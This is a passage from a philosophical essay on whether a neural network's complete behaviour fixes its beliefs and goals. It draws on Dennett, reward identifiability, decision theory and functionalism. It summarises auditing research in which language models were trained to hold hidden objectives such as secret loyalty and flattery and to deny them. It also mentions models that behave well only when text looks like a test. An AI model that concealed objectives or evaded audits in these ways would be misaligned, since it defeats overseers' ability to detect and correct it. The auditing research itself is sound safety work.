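This comes to about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, about 730 if 25% are, and 900 if half are, at which point mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if no one ever thinks of that description.

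Describing a system in terms of beliefs can be much shorter than describing its parts. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Someone could in principle build a chess computer in it out of trillions of cells. Predicting the computer's next move from the rule would mean calculating the state of every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognises that it plays chess only has to look for a good move, and will usually predict correctly.

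Dennett calls his position mild realism. He places it between the views of Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs must be definite structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, who thought that the pattern exists only in the mind of the observer. Against Rorty, Dennett points out that nobody gets rich by betting on astrology, and that people who predict others by their beliefs do much better than astrologers.

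But Dennett is less of a realist than this may suggest. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman, Ella. Some of their predictions also differ, including whether she will take her own life. Each is right often enough for the interpretation to be useful, and each dismisses the failures as noise. Dennett thinks that both could go on like this indefinitely, and that no deeper fact would establish which of them has identified Ella's real beliefs.

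One of Dennett's pictures is much like network A. He made it with the same program as the others, but added so much noise that no trace of the bars remains. He resists saying that the bars are still there but indiscernible, because a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise. He would presumably also resist saying that A's constant answers contain a hidden pattern of judgements. Yet he remarks that anyone who looked at the program behind the pictures would see the bars clearly. Similarly, anyone who looks at A's activations will find that v is negative for false statements and positive for true ones. That rule considerably shortens a list of the activations, so by Dennett's test v is a real pattern in the activations, though not in the outputs. His test does not determine which data to examine. He looks for beliefs in behaviour because he thinks we talk about beliefs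 mainly to predict what people will do.

### Goal-directedness

AI safety researchers debated a similar restriction in 2020. They use "goal-directedness" for the degree to which a system follows a goal, and they wanted to know whether less goal-directed systems would be safer and could still compete with other systems. One researcher argued that a property meant to answer these questions should depend only on a system's complete behaviour, because safety and competitiveness depend only on that behaviour.

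The argument assumes that a system's safety S is a function f of its goal-directedness G, and that f never gives two different values of G the same S. Two systems with the same complete behaviour are equally safe, so f(G₁) = f(G₂), and therefore G₁ = G₂. It follows that a system that reasons its way to each answer is no more goal-directed than a table that stores all the same answers, like the lookup machine in Ned Block's thought experiment about intelligence.

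The researcher proposed defining goal-directedness as if one knew everything the system would do, and then using the system's inner structure to compute it. The inner structure is still needed because nobody can list a system's complete behaviour, and the code or the weights are usually all that anyone has to work with.

The supposition about f is difficult to defend. One critic compared goal-directedness with anger, which helps people predict whether someone is safe to be near. Two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one may be tired and go to bed. So safety is not a function of anger alone, and an angry person and a calm one can be equally safe. Anger is also difficult to define by behaviour, since some angry people only fantasise about throwing a punch and some calm people pretend to be angry.

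Another critic objected that goals produce behaviour. Whether a system is safe or dangerous depends on its behaviour, but it does not follow that its goals do too. In the same way, the time a clock shows depends on how its hands move, but the mechanism that moves them does not. Speaks raises a related difficulty for Ryle. "She walked down the hall because she wanted coffee" seems to name a cause of the walk, whereas "the glass broke because it was prone to break" does not seem to explain the break in the same way.

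Dennett has a reply to the complaint that behavioural accounts leave beliefs with no role in causing actions. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" attracts a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because the same lettering leads passers-by to different beliefs. Changing what the sign means changes the size of the crowd, and Dennett thinks this is enough to make the belief a cause. If he is right, we can explain actions by beliefs without first finding those beliefs in the brain. This answers the complaint, but it does not show that two systems with the same behaviour must have the same internal causes.

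The critic who had brought up anger also doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically in every situation without similar thinking inside them, except by using an impossibly large table. Everyday concepts should not have to fit cases so remote from experience. The critic's example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by searching through possible continuations. Its network for evaluating positions plays well even without the search. It would be hard to tell from their moves that the full program and the network play in different ways, but knowing that they do helps to predict what each will do in unfamiliar positions. If the critic's doubt is justified, the third step of the four-step argument applies to few highly capable systems. It would still apply to small constructed networks like A and B, so the question of principle remains.

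After these replies, the researcher conceded that the argument from prediction probably failed, and agreed that examining a system's inner workings was the only practical way to learn how goal-directed it is. The researcher still held that two systems with the same complete behaviour should count as equally goal-directed, because goal-directedness was a valuable concept for what it indicated about safety and competitiveness. Other matters, such as someone's well-being, might not be entirely about behaviour.

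This is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to predict a finished system's outputs. A developer who intends to keep training the system needs to know more, because one of two systems that behave alike may be only a small adjustment away from pursuing a dangerous goal, just as A is closer than B to giving correct answers. In any case, a recommendation about how to use "goal-directed" does not make claims about inner differences meaningless.

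### Inputs that nobody can try

Complete behaviour is also much less observable than the word "behaviour" suggests. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. If a trillion computers had each tried a trillion inputs a second since the beginning of the universe, they would have tried fewer than 10^42.

Random sampling can limit how common exceptions are likely to be. If n randomly chosen inputs all produce the expected answer, one can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 3/n of the total. Three million successful tests would put the limit at one in a million. But a millionth of 10^4,699 possible inputs is still 10^4,693, and a dangerous instruction might be among them.

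Some differences in behaviour exist but would take too much computation to find. Suppose a programmer multiplies two 300-digit primes to make a 600-digit number, N, and then destroys all record of the primes. The programmer stores N in a program that answers "no" if its input is two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N, and "yes" to everything else. The program can check a pair of numbers almost instantly, but no publicly known method could factor N on existing computers in a reasonable time. So nobody can produce an input that would make the program answer "no", although such inputs exist.

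If N were a 600-digit prime instead, the program would answer "yes" to every input, because no two whole numbers greater than 1 have a prime as their product. Nobody could tell the two programs apart by running them, but anyone who can read the code could do it easily, because fast primality tests can show that the original N is not prime without finding its factors.

A defender of the second step has to count this difference as real, since it is a difference in complete behaviour. But all the evidence for it comes from inspecting the programs' inner structure, which is easy to do, while the difference in behaviour cannot be observed. So the second step cannot be justified on the grounds that behaviour is observable and inner structure is not.

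A test can also destroy the disposition it is meant to reveal. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts off the current the moment a conductor touches the wire. Calling the wire live ordinarily means that current would flow if a conductor touched it, but here none would, even though the wire is live now. David Lewis proposed in the 1990s that we instead ask what would happen if the wire kept, for long enough, the internal property that makes it live. This deals with Martin's case, but it refers to something inside the wire.

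A language model that behaves well only when the text looks like a test differs from Martin's wire, because its complete behaviour already includes how it would answer both kinds of text, and the model need not change between them. A service that replaces one network with another whenever an inspector connects would be more like the wire.

Network A resembles a fragile glass in thick packing. The glass would not break if someone dropped it, but people still call it fragile because they regard the packing as separate from the glass. If A's subtraction is like packing, A is disposed to answer "false" to false statements, and the subtraction blocks that response. If the subtraction is part of A, A has no such disposition. Lewis's question does not settle which description is right, because the subtraction blocks the response even while A keeps computing v. A's complete behaviour does not settle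 it either, so a theory that defines beliefs by dispositions needs some other way of determining what belongs to the system.

### Looking for hidden behaviours in 56 models

Researchers often look inside a network to learn about behaviour they have not yet seen. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues audited a model with a hidden objective. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built a larger set of models for comparing auditing methods.

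They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. For each behaviour, one group of models learned from conversations that demonstrated it, and another from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, again using two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out, every model showed it more strongly than the original Llama did. These models therefore differ from A, whose verdict would never affect any output, because a correct claim about one of them predicts something it would do in the right circumstances.

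The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most versions of the experiment, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the hidden behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone.

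Several of the tools worked on activations. One, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The team applied it to the model's activations on 50 general questions, so it could give the auditor a lead even if the model's answers revealed nothing. They also tried steering, which adds a chosen quantity to the activations to make the model more forthcoming.

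The tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. The activation oracle and one kind of steering did best, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Another kind of steering, meant to make the models more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues without improving the audit, because the auditor seldom used the tool, could not separate the clues from the noise or failed to turn them into a hypothesis.

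The most successful tools had another language model write many varied inputs and collected the responses, without using activations. One version gave the model raw text to continue, without the markers that normally separate a user's words from the model's, and raised the auditor's success rate to 58.0%. Another version, which reached 53.2%, used a technique introduced by Marks and colleagues in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Ordinary users of a chat service never send such inputs, but a network's complete behaviour includes its responses to them.

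## What complete behaviour leaves undecided about goals and beliefs

Even a model's complete behaviour would not determine its goals or beliefs, because different goals or beliefs can lead to the same choices. Results in reinforcement learning and decision theory show the extent of this ambiguity and which further assumptions would remove it.

### Rewards and policies

Researchers usually study goals in a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent in a world. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by assigning a number, R(s, a, s′), to each step. A policy specifies an action for every state. If the states are all the inputs a network could receive, the network's policy is its complete behaviour.

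The agent discounts later rewards. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes a in s and makes the best choices afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and max is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes an action with the highest value.

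### Adding a potential

Programmers sometimes add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, and this can change which policy is best. In slides on reward shaping titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its programmers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

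In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the potential rises towards the goal and there is no discounting (γ = 1), a cyclist who rides in a circle gets no extra reward overall, because riding away from the goal cancels the reward gained by riding towards it.

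The proof that the best policy stays the same takes only a few lines. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again inside the max:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Now write Q′(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and R′ for the reward with the extra term. The equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[R′(s, a, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)]

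This is the Bellman equation for R′, and when γ is below 1 it has only one solution, so Q′ gives the action values under the new reward. The value of every action in state s has dropped by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. The proof works for any probabilities of moving between states, so the result holds in every environment.

Suppose an agent has two possible moves, each of which ends the game, with rewards of 1 and 2. Let Φ be 5 at the start and 0 once the game is over. Adding the change in Φ to each reward gives 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 and 2 + 0 − 5 = −3. Both moves now bring a loss instead of a gain, but the second is still better by one point, so nobody could tell from the agent's policy whether it was pursuing a gain or limiting a loss.

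Ng and colleagues also proved that, if we know nothing more about the environment, the only changes sure to preserve the best policy are adding a potential and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

In a single known environment, many more reward functions lead to the same policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. Observing all the optimal actions in every state shows which actions are best but not by how much. In the two-move game, rewards of −1,000 and 7 would fit the observations as well as 1 and 2.

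An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards than one that makes none. Suppose it takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the action's value and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and the agent has two moves, it picks the second about 73% of the time whether the rewards are 1 and 2 or −4 and −3, but about 88% of the time if they are 2 and 4. An observer can therefore work out the difference between the two values, but only if they know β, because doubling the rewards changes the behaviour in the same way as doubling β.

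Even with β known, Skalse and colleagues found that two things remain ambiguous. These are the choice of potential and how an action's reward is spread over its possible outcomes, since behaviour depends only on the average. If a lever opens room X or room Y with equal probability, a reward of 3 for either room has the same average as a reward of 13 for X and −7 for Y. An agent with either reward function will pull the lever if the alternative is worth 0. But if someone rewires the lever so that it always opens Y, it is worth pulling only for the agent that gets 3 for either room.

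Whether these two agents differ in complete behaviour depends on their input. A language model that reads a description of the lever can respond differently to the rewired one, so its complete behaviour would show which rewards it acts on. A network whose only input is "you are at the lever" has to give the same response before and after the rewiring, and the difference would appear only if it went on learning. Skalse and colleagues regard an ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use, so by their standard the ambiguity about the lever is harmless as long as nobody rewires it.

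### Agents that are still learning

Rewards of 1 and 2 lead to the same best policy as rewards of −4 and −3, but the two pairs may not be equivalent while an agent is still learning what its actions are worth. A simple learner might start with an estimate of 0 for each move, always make the move with the higher estimate, and make the first move if the estimates are equal. After each move, it replaces that move's estimate with the reward it received.

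With rewards of 1 and 2, the learner tries the first move and raises its estimate for that move to 1. The estimate for the second move is still 0, so the learner makes the first move forever and never tries the better one. With rewards of −4 and −3, it tries the first move and lowers the estimate to −4. The second move's estimate of 0 is now higher, so the learner tries that move and gets −3. This is higher than −4, so it makes the second move, the better one, from then on.

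If the observer doesn't know the starting estimates, behaviour during learning again leaves the reward function ambiguous. A learner with rewards of 1 and 2 that begins with estimates of 5 will also try both moves and settle on the second. The same ambiguity arises in Q-learning, a standard method that adjusts estimates of action values after each step. Adding a potential to the rewards has the same effect on the agent's choices as adding Φ(s) to its starting estimates, because the two sets of estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). In a small program, we can read both the rewards and the starting estimates directly.

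Changing the discount factor can also end the equivalence. A potential chosen for γ = 0.9 no longer cancels out if the agent discounts at 0.5 instead, so the best policy may change.

### A rational agent and its mirror image

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, perhaps with some random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, which can be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to work out both p and R from it.

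In the two-move game, an agent with rewards of 1 and 2 that always makes the best move will make the second one, and so will an agent with rewards of −1 and −2 that always makes the worst move. The same construction works for any agent. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R does what p does with R, because the two minus signs cancel. A chess champion's moves, for example, could come from a player who is trying to win and is very good at it or from one who is trying to lose and is very bad at it.

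Unlike the ambiguity about the lever, this one remains however many environments we observe, because the mirror-image agent makes the worst choice by its own goals in all of them. In a more extreme case, a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce the same policy, so every reward function fits every policy. "The network's goal is R" therefore rules out no behaviour unless we add an assumption about how the network pursues its goals.

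### Whether simplicity would select the right pair

A natural reply is that we should choose the simplest explanation, and that an agent which is systematically wrong about everything is not a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using a standard measure of something's complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

Any pair of planner and reward function that fits a policy contains enough information to compute it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are close to the simplest explanation there is. In one, the reward function gives 1 for doing exactly what the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward. In another, the reward is 0 for everything and the planner produces the policy regardless. The mirror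 image of a sensible pair is also hardly more complex than the original, because it adds only two minus signs.

I think this shows that simplicity isn't enough by itself, but explanations whose programs are "close" in length can still differ greatly in probability. If we halve the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program, a difference of only 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. That might be enough to dismiss the mirror image if its program were always the longer one, but which program is longer depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in instruction for "take the highest" favours the rational agent, and one with an instruction for "take the lowest" favours its mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could even design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program of all, but choosing a language for that reason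 requires already having decided which pair is sensible.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair for a human being is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. As evidence, they point to how detailed human biases are and how much human judgements vary. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Americans and Indians also gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. But disagreement about how to separate a person's goals from their mistakes does not prove that every good way of doing it is complex. The conjecture is probably false for some artificial agents. The shortest description of a chess program's behaviour may well be that it searches a certain number of moves ahead for a win. The sensible pair would then be as simple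 as any other, though its mirror image would still be equally simple.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality that they have not learned from observation alone. Anyone who takes the intentional stance makes such an assumption by treating a system as rational. One could defend this assumption as part of what "goal" means, since we would hardly call something an agent's goal if the agent worked against it at every opportunity. That rules out an agent that always acts against its own goals, but it does not settle cases of ordinary irrationality. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the suspense or may overestimate the chance of winning, and both explanations fit what "goal" means.

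### Probabilities and utilities

The lottery player's case also involves belief, and decision theory has an exact version of the problem. In the standard theory, an agent gives each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a utility, and prefers the bet with the highest expected utility. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. But the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state.

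Suppose Ann thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and an outcome x has utility u(x) for her in either. Ben gives rain a probability of 0.25 and dry weather 0.75. He values every outcome at 2u(x) if it rains and at two thirds of u(x) if it stays dry. Consider a bet that yields x in rain and y in dry weather. Its expected utility for Ben is

0.25 × 2u(x) + 0.75 × (2/3)u(y) = 0.5u(x) + 0.5u(y)

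This is the bet's expected utility for Ann, so they rank every bet in the same order. As *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* explains, we can replace a probability p(s) with any other probability c(s) that is not zero where p(s) is above zero, and multiply the utilities in that state by p(s)/c(s), without changing the ranking. It is normal for utilities to vary with the state, since an umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain.

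A common way of paying for accurate forecasts would not separate Ann from Ben. Each reports a probability q of rain and receives 1 − (1 − q)² points if it rains and 1 − q² if it does not. An agent who values a point equally in both cases does best by reporting what it believes. If u is the number of points, Ann reports 50%. Ben weighs the two payments exactly as she does, so he also reports 50%, although he believes the chance is 25%.

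New evidence doesn't make Ann's and Ben's preferences differ either. Suppose dark clouds appear, which happens on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. By Bayes' theorem, Ann's probability of rain rises to 0.8 and Ben's to 4/7. Multiplying Ben's new probabilities by 2 and 2/3 gives 8/7 for rain and 2/7 for dry weather, a ratio of 4 to 1. Ann's 0.8 and 0.2 have the same ratio, so she and Ben still prefer the same bets. By contrast, a learner with rewards of 1 and 2 may never catch up with one that has rewards of −4 and −3.

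Ann and Ben might bet differently if their goal changed. Suppose each agrees to bet for a friend who values money equally in all weathers. If they use the friend's utilities with their own probabilities, Ben will bet on dry weather and Ann will have no preference. If Ben still bets exactly as Ann does, we could still say that he uses utilities of 2 and 2/3 for the friend as well. But if the same factors appear whatever his goal, it is more natural to count them as part of his belief and say that he thinks rain has a 50% chance after all.

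This suggests a way to test what a language model believes, since its complete behaviour includes how it would choose under many different goals. The choices would not prove what it believes, because an observer could always defend a different interpretation by adjusting the utilities again for each goal. But needing a new adjustment every time could make that interpretation look very contrived.

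### Treating the equivalence class as the whole meaning

One response to these results is that a claim about an agent's beliefs or goals means only what all equally good descriptions have in common. This is clearly right in some cases. 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature, and neither number is more correct. Similarly, in decision theory, adding 5 to all of an agent's utilities changes nothing about the agent.

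*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls those who extend this to every description that yields the same preferences constructivists. They think probabilities summarise preferences, so Ann and Ben have the same beliefs. Realists think degrees of belief are psychologically real and help cause preferences, but they can still accept that some descriptions differ only in notation. For example, we could multiply all Ann's probabilities by 10, or replace each p with 9p + 1 and change the formula for expected utility to compensate. The paper defends the view that changes like these make no psychological difference, but the change from Ann's probabilities to Ben's does.

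Constructivism becomes less attractive when we apply it to goals. Every possible reward function fits a given policy when paired with some planner, and these descriptions have only the policy in common. If a claim about goals means only what the descriptions share, "the network wants to win" means the same as "the network wants to lose", and neither adds anything to a list of the network's moves. The same would be true of claims about what people want.

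A constructivist can avoid this by requiring the planner to be rational. The equivalence class is then much smaller, and the differences within it may amount to little more than those between Celsius and Fahrenheit. This convention is sensible for many purposes, but it is the convention that excludes the mirror image, not the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone no longer determines the content of the claim.

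### Mentalism and behaviourism in economics

Economists have had the same argument about human preferences. In a 2008 essay, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called mindless economics. According to Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer held that only people's choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same consequences for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that explain choices.

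Their main objection is that these views confuse evidence with meaning. Archaeologists study broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Another objection is that there is no good reason to fix forever what counts as evidence. Microscopes let scientists observe things their predecessors could only speculate about, and economists may come to treat what people say or what happens in their brains as evidence.

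One of Dietrich and List's examples, borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen, is a dinner guest who prefers larger apples. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one. When only the medium and small apples are left, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone explains both choices, because the guest picks the medium apple over the small one the first time and reverses that the second time. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on a complicated preference that depends on which other apples are on offer. Dietrich and List argue that these explanations involve different mental processes and lead us to expect different answers if we question the guest and different behaviour in other settings.

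This is a good argument against relying on a limited set of choices, but it is weaker against someone who accepts complete behaviour as the standard, because what the guest would say and do elsewhere is also behaviour. To answer that person, Dietrich and List need their claim that the mental processes themselves would differ.

They also argue more generally for taking such processes seriously. Scientists normally accept that the things their best theories refer to, such as electrons, are real. The best theories of decision refer to preferences and beliefs, so we should provisionally accept that these are real too. I find this a persuasive reason to think that people have beliefs, but it does not show which beliefs they have. A theory that attributes Ann's probabilities to someone refers to beliefs and preferences just as much as one that attributes Ben's.

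Dietrich and List distinguish questions whose answers the available evidence does not reveal from questions that have no answer. They think most economists would say there is no answer to whether someone's utility in one situation is twice their utility in another. We cannot tell which kind of question two theories disagree about just from the fact that they predict the same choices.

### What could be settled from inside

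Inner structure could put some of these disputes in one category and some in the other. Suppose a program bets as Ann and Ben do. It stores the numbers 0.25 and 0.75, revises them when clouds appear, and uses them whenever it predicts the weather. Separately, it stores the factors 2 and 2/3, which never change with the evidence and which it applies only to the value of outcomes. That is a good reason to describe it as having Ben's beliefs. Another program that bets the same way might store 0.5 and 0.5, with no such factors.

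A third program might choose bets from a table that contains only the products, such as 0.5u(x). Nothing in it would correspond to a probability separate from a utility. There would then be no fact about whether it has Ann's beliefs or Ben's, and constructivists would be right about that program.

Inspection can also help with the mirror image, but a minus sign inside a program is not enough to identify it. One route planner may choose the route with the smallest length, while another multiplies each length by −1 and chooses the highest result, which gives the same route. Nobody would say that the first planner wants long journeys and fails to get them. The numbers represent a goal only through the way the rest of the program uses them.

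Suppose instead that a program scores routes, spends most of its time trying to improve the high-scoring ones and saves the best for later use, but its last line prints the lowest-scoring route. We then have some reason to say that the program is aiming at high scores and that something goes wrong at the end. A different program could print the same route as this one for every possible input without any such conflict between its parts.

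## Functionalism and systems that behave alike but work differently

Functionalists think that relations between a system's parts, such as the conflict inside the route program that prints its lowest-scoring route, help determine what the system believes and wants. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) define functionalism as the view that mental states are specified by their causal relations to inputs, outputs and other inner states. Behaviourists leave out the relations to other inner states.

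### States that a table defines

Putnam (1975) proposed in *The nature of mental states* that pain is a functional state. He described an organism by a machine table, which gives the probability of each possible next state and movement for every combination of an inner state and a set of sensory inputs. The table does not specify what the states are made of, so an octopus and a human can both be in pain even if their brains have little in common. Putnam remarked that such a table could describe even a body joined to a soul.

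A table can distinguish inner states that make no difference to behaviour. Suppose two boxes each have a button and a lamp that is always lit. The first button switches its box between two inner states, while the second is connected to nothing. The boxes have different tables even though their outputs are always the same. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, pointed out that on this approach psychological states "which have no behavioral expressions might nevertheless be distinct".

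Block and Fodor also reported a difficulty that Putnam had noticed. Anything fits a machine table with a single state if no change in it counts as a change of state, so the theory has to assume that each organism has one best description. Block and Fodor went on to reject the view that mental states are machine-table states, partly because it does not distinguish lasting states such as beliefs from passing ones such as sensations.

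### A theory of one belief and one goal

David Lewis developed another way of defining inner states, using an idea Frank Ramsey had in the 1920s. Lewis imagined a detective who explains a murder by saying what X, Y and Z did, without knowing who they are. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to have done those things, they are X, Y and Z. Lewis thought that words such as "belief" get their meaning in a similar way, from a theory about what inner states do.

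Here is a very small theory of that kind, about someone who drinks coffee:

1. Seeing coffee in the kitchen causes the belief that there is coffee there.
2. Seeing that the pot is empty ends this belief, but not the goal of getting coffee.
3. Four hours without coffee cause the goal, and drinking coffee ends it.
4. The belief and the goal together cause the person to walk to the kitchen, and neither does so alone.

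To remove the mental terms, replace the belief with x and the goal with y throughout, and write T(x, y) for the result. The theory then becomes the claim that two states exist which do all this:

∃x ∃y T(x, y)

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and logicians call the whole formula a Ramsey sentence. It provides a definition of each state:

- A person believes there is coffee in the kitchen if and only if ∃x ∃y (T(x, y) and the person is in x).
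- A person has the goal of getting coffee if and only if ∃x ∃y (T(x, y) and the person is in y).

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block notes that Lewis's method eliminates mental terms but keeps the terms for inputs and outputs. The definitions still contain "coffee", "pot" and "walking", but not "belief" or "goal". Because the method introduces x and y together, it also avoids the circularity that Chisholm and Geach found in behaviourist definitions, which could not define a belief without mentioning a goal.

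A Ramsey sentence, unlike the theory that Craig's method produces, is true only if the inner states exist, so it can be false of a system that produces all the right outputs in some other way.

A serious theory would have far more clauses, including some about how beliefs lead to other beliefs. Functionalists disagree about where to find them. Lewis thought we could find them by reflecting on what mental words ordinarily mean, while Putnam left the task to scientists. Not every clause has to be exactly right. Lewis, in *Naming the Colours*, requires only that something does what the theory describes, "or near enough".

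### Two robots that fetch coffee

Two robots could both behave as the small theory describes. One, the switch robot, has two switches. Its camera turns the first on when it detects coffee and off when it detects an empty pot. A timer turns the second on after four hours, and drinking coffee turns it off. The motor runs when both switches are on.

The dial robot has one dial with four positions and a table of rules for moving it:

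| Position | Sees coffee | Sees empty pot | Four hours pass | Drinks coffee | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to 2 | stay | go to 3 | stay | off |
| 2 | stay | go to 1 | go to 4 | stay | off |
| 3 | go to 4 | stay | stay | go to 1 | off |
| 4 | stay | go to 3 | stay | go to 2 | on |

The robots have the same complete behaviour, but a technician could tell them apart by damaging them. If the technician cuts the wire from the camera to the switch, the switch robot never responds to coffee again. The dial robot has two separate rules for responding to coffee, one for position 1 and one for position 3. If the technician erases only the rule for position 3, the robot ignores coffee it sees when it already wants some, but it still walks to the kitchen later if it sees the coffee before it wants any.

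Whether the dial robot believes that there is coffee depends on what counts as a state. "Being at position 2 or 4" does what x does in the theory, and "being at position 3 or 4" does what y does. If any such combination of positions counts as a state, both robots have the belief, but if x and y must be separate parts, only the switch robot has it. Functionalists have to choose, which is the same difficulty that Block and Fodor met when they needed a best description. Whichever they choose, "this robot's belief and goal are separate parts" is true of the switch robot and false of the dial robot, although their outputs are the same. A claim about functional organisation can therefore be true of only one of two behaviourally equivalent systems.

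Functionalism also limits what can be a belief. The fourth clause requires x to help cause an action. If a kind of state never helped to cause an action in any system, whatever other states it occurred with, it would not be a belief under this theory, however reliably a probe detected it.

This limit is different from the requirement on meaning, though the two are easy to confuse. "Beliefs are the kind of state that guides action" describes a kind of state, and it allows for particular beliefs that never guide any action. It also doesn't imply that systems with the same outputs have the same beliefs. The four-step argument needs that further claim, which functionalists reject.

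### Mad pain and the choice of a population

The limit leaves open whether a state must be able to affect action in the system that has it. Lewis discussed this in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). Alter, Howell and Kind, in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, describe his puzzle as how a physicalist theory can allow for both pain without its typical causes and effects and pain in creatures physically unlike us. Lewis's madman is a human whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. Lewis's Martian reacts to pain as we do, but its pain consists in the inflation of small cavities in its feet.

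Lewis held that someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. Ideally, that population is us, since "pain" is our word; it includes the individual in question; the individual is not exceptional in it; and it is a natural kind, such as a species. The ordinary Martian belongs with other Martians, although they are not us. The madman is in pain because his brain is in the state that causes wincing and complaint in other humans, who are still the appropriate population for him although he is exceptional among them. Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extended the idea to a person's beliefs, desires and meanings.

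For a neural network, the appropriate population is much less obvious. Exact copies of a network all work in the same way, so no copy could be exceptional among them. Networks trained further from the same starting weights, such as the 56 versions of Llama in AuditBench, are a better choice because researchers can look for the same pattern of activations in each one and see what it usually does. Networks of the same design trained from different random weights are harder to compare, because a unit in one may do a different job from the unit in the same place in another.

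Network A could count as a madman among networks. Suppose its developers began with a network in which the verdict v determined the answer, and later added the layer that subtracts it. If A belongs to the same population as the earlier version and its other descendants, v may play the role of belief in that population, and A would then have the belief even though its behaviour never shows it. If instead someone wrote A's weights by hand and nothing like it has ever existed, v has no such role in any population, and A does not have the belief. Two networks with identical weights could therefore differ in what they believe because of their histories. The difference would be meaningful because training records would be evidence for it, but nobody could discover it by examining the weights.

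Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, regards consequences like these as reasons to reject Lewis's account. He imagines atoms that happen to form a completely paralysed person whose brain is exactly like yours. This person is the only member of their population, and none of their brain states affects behaviour, so on Lewis's account they believe nothing. He also imagines a species in which one brain state acts as a belief in half the members and as a desire in the other half, so that no state is the normal one for belief. Lewis accepted that such a case might have no definite answer, but we should expect this kind of variation among units in separately trained networks.

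A researcher can avoid much of this difficulty by stating the comparison. For example, others can check the claim "In the network that A came from, v determined the answer" without deciding which population is the right one.

### Block's lookup machine

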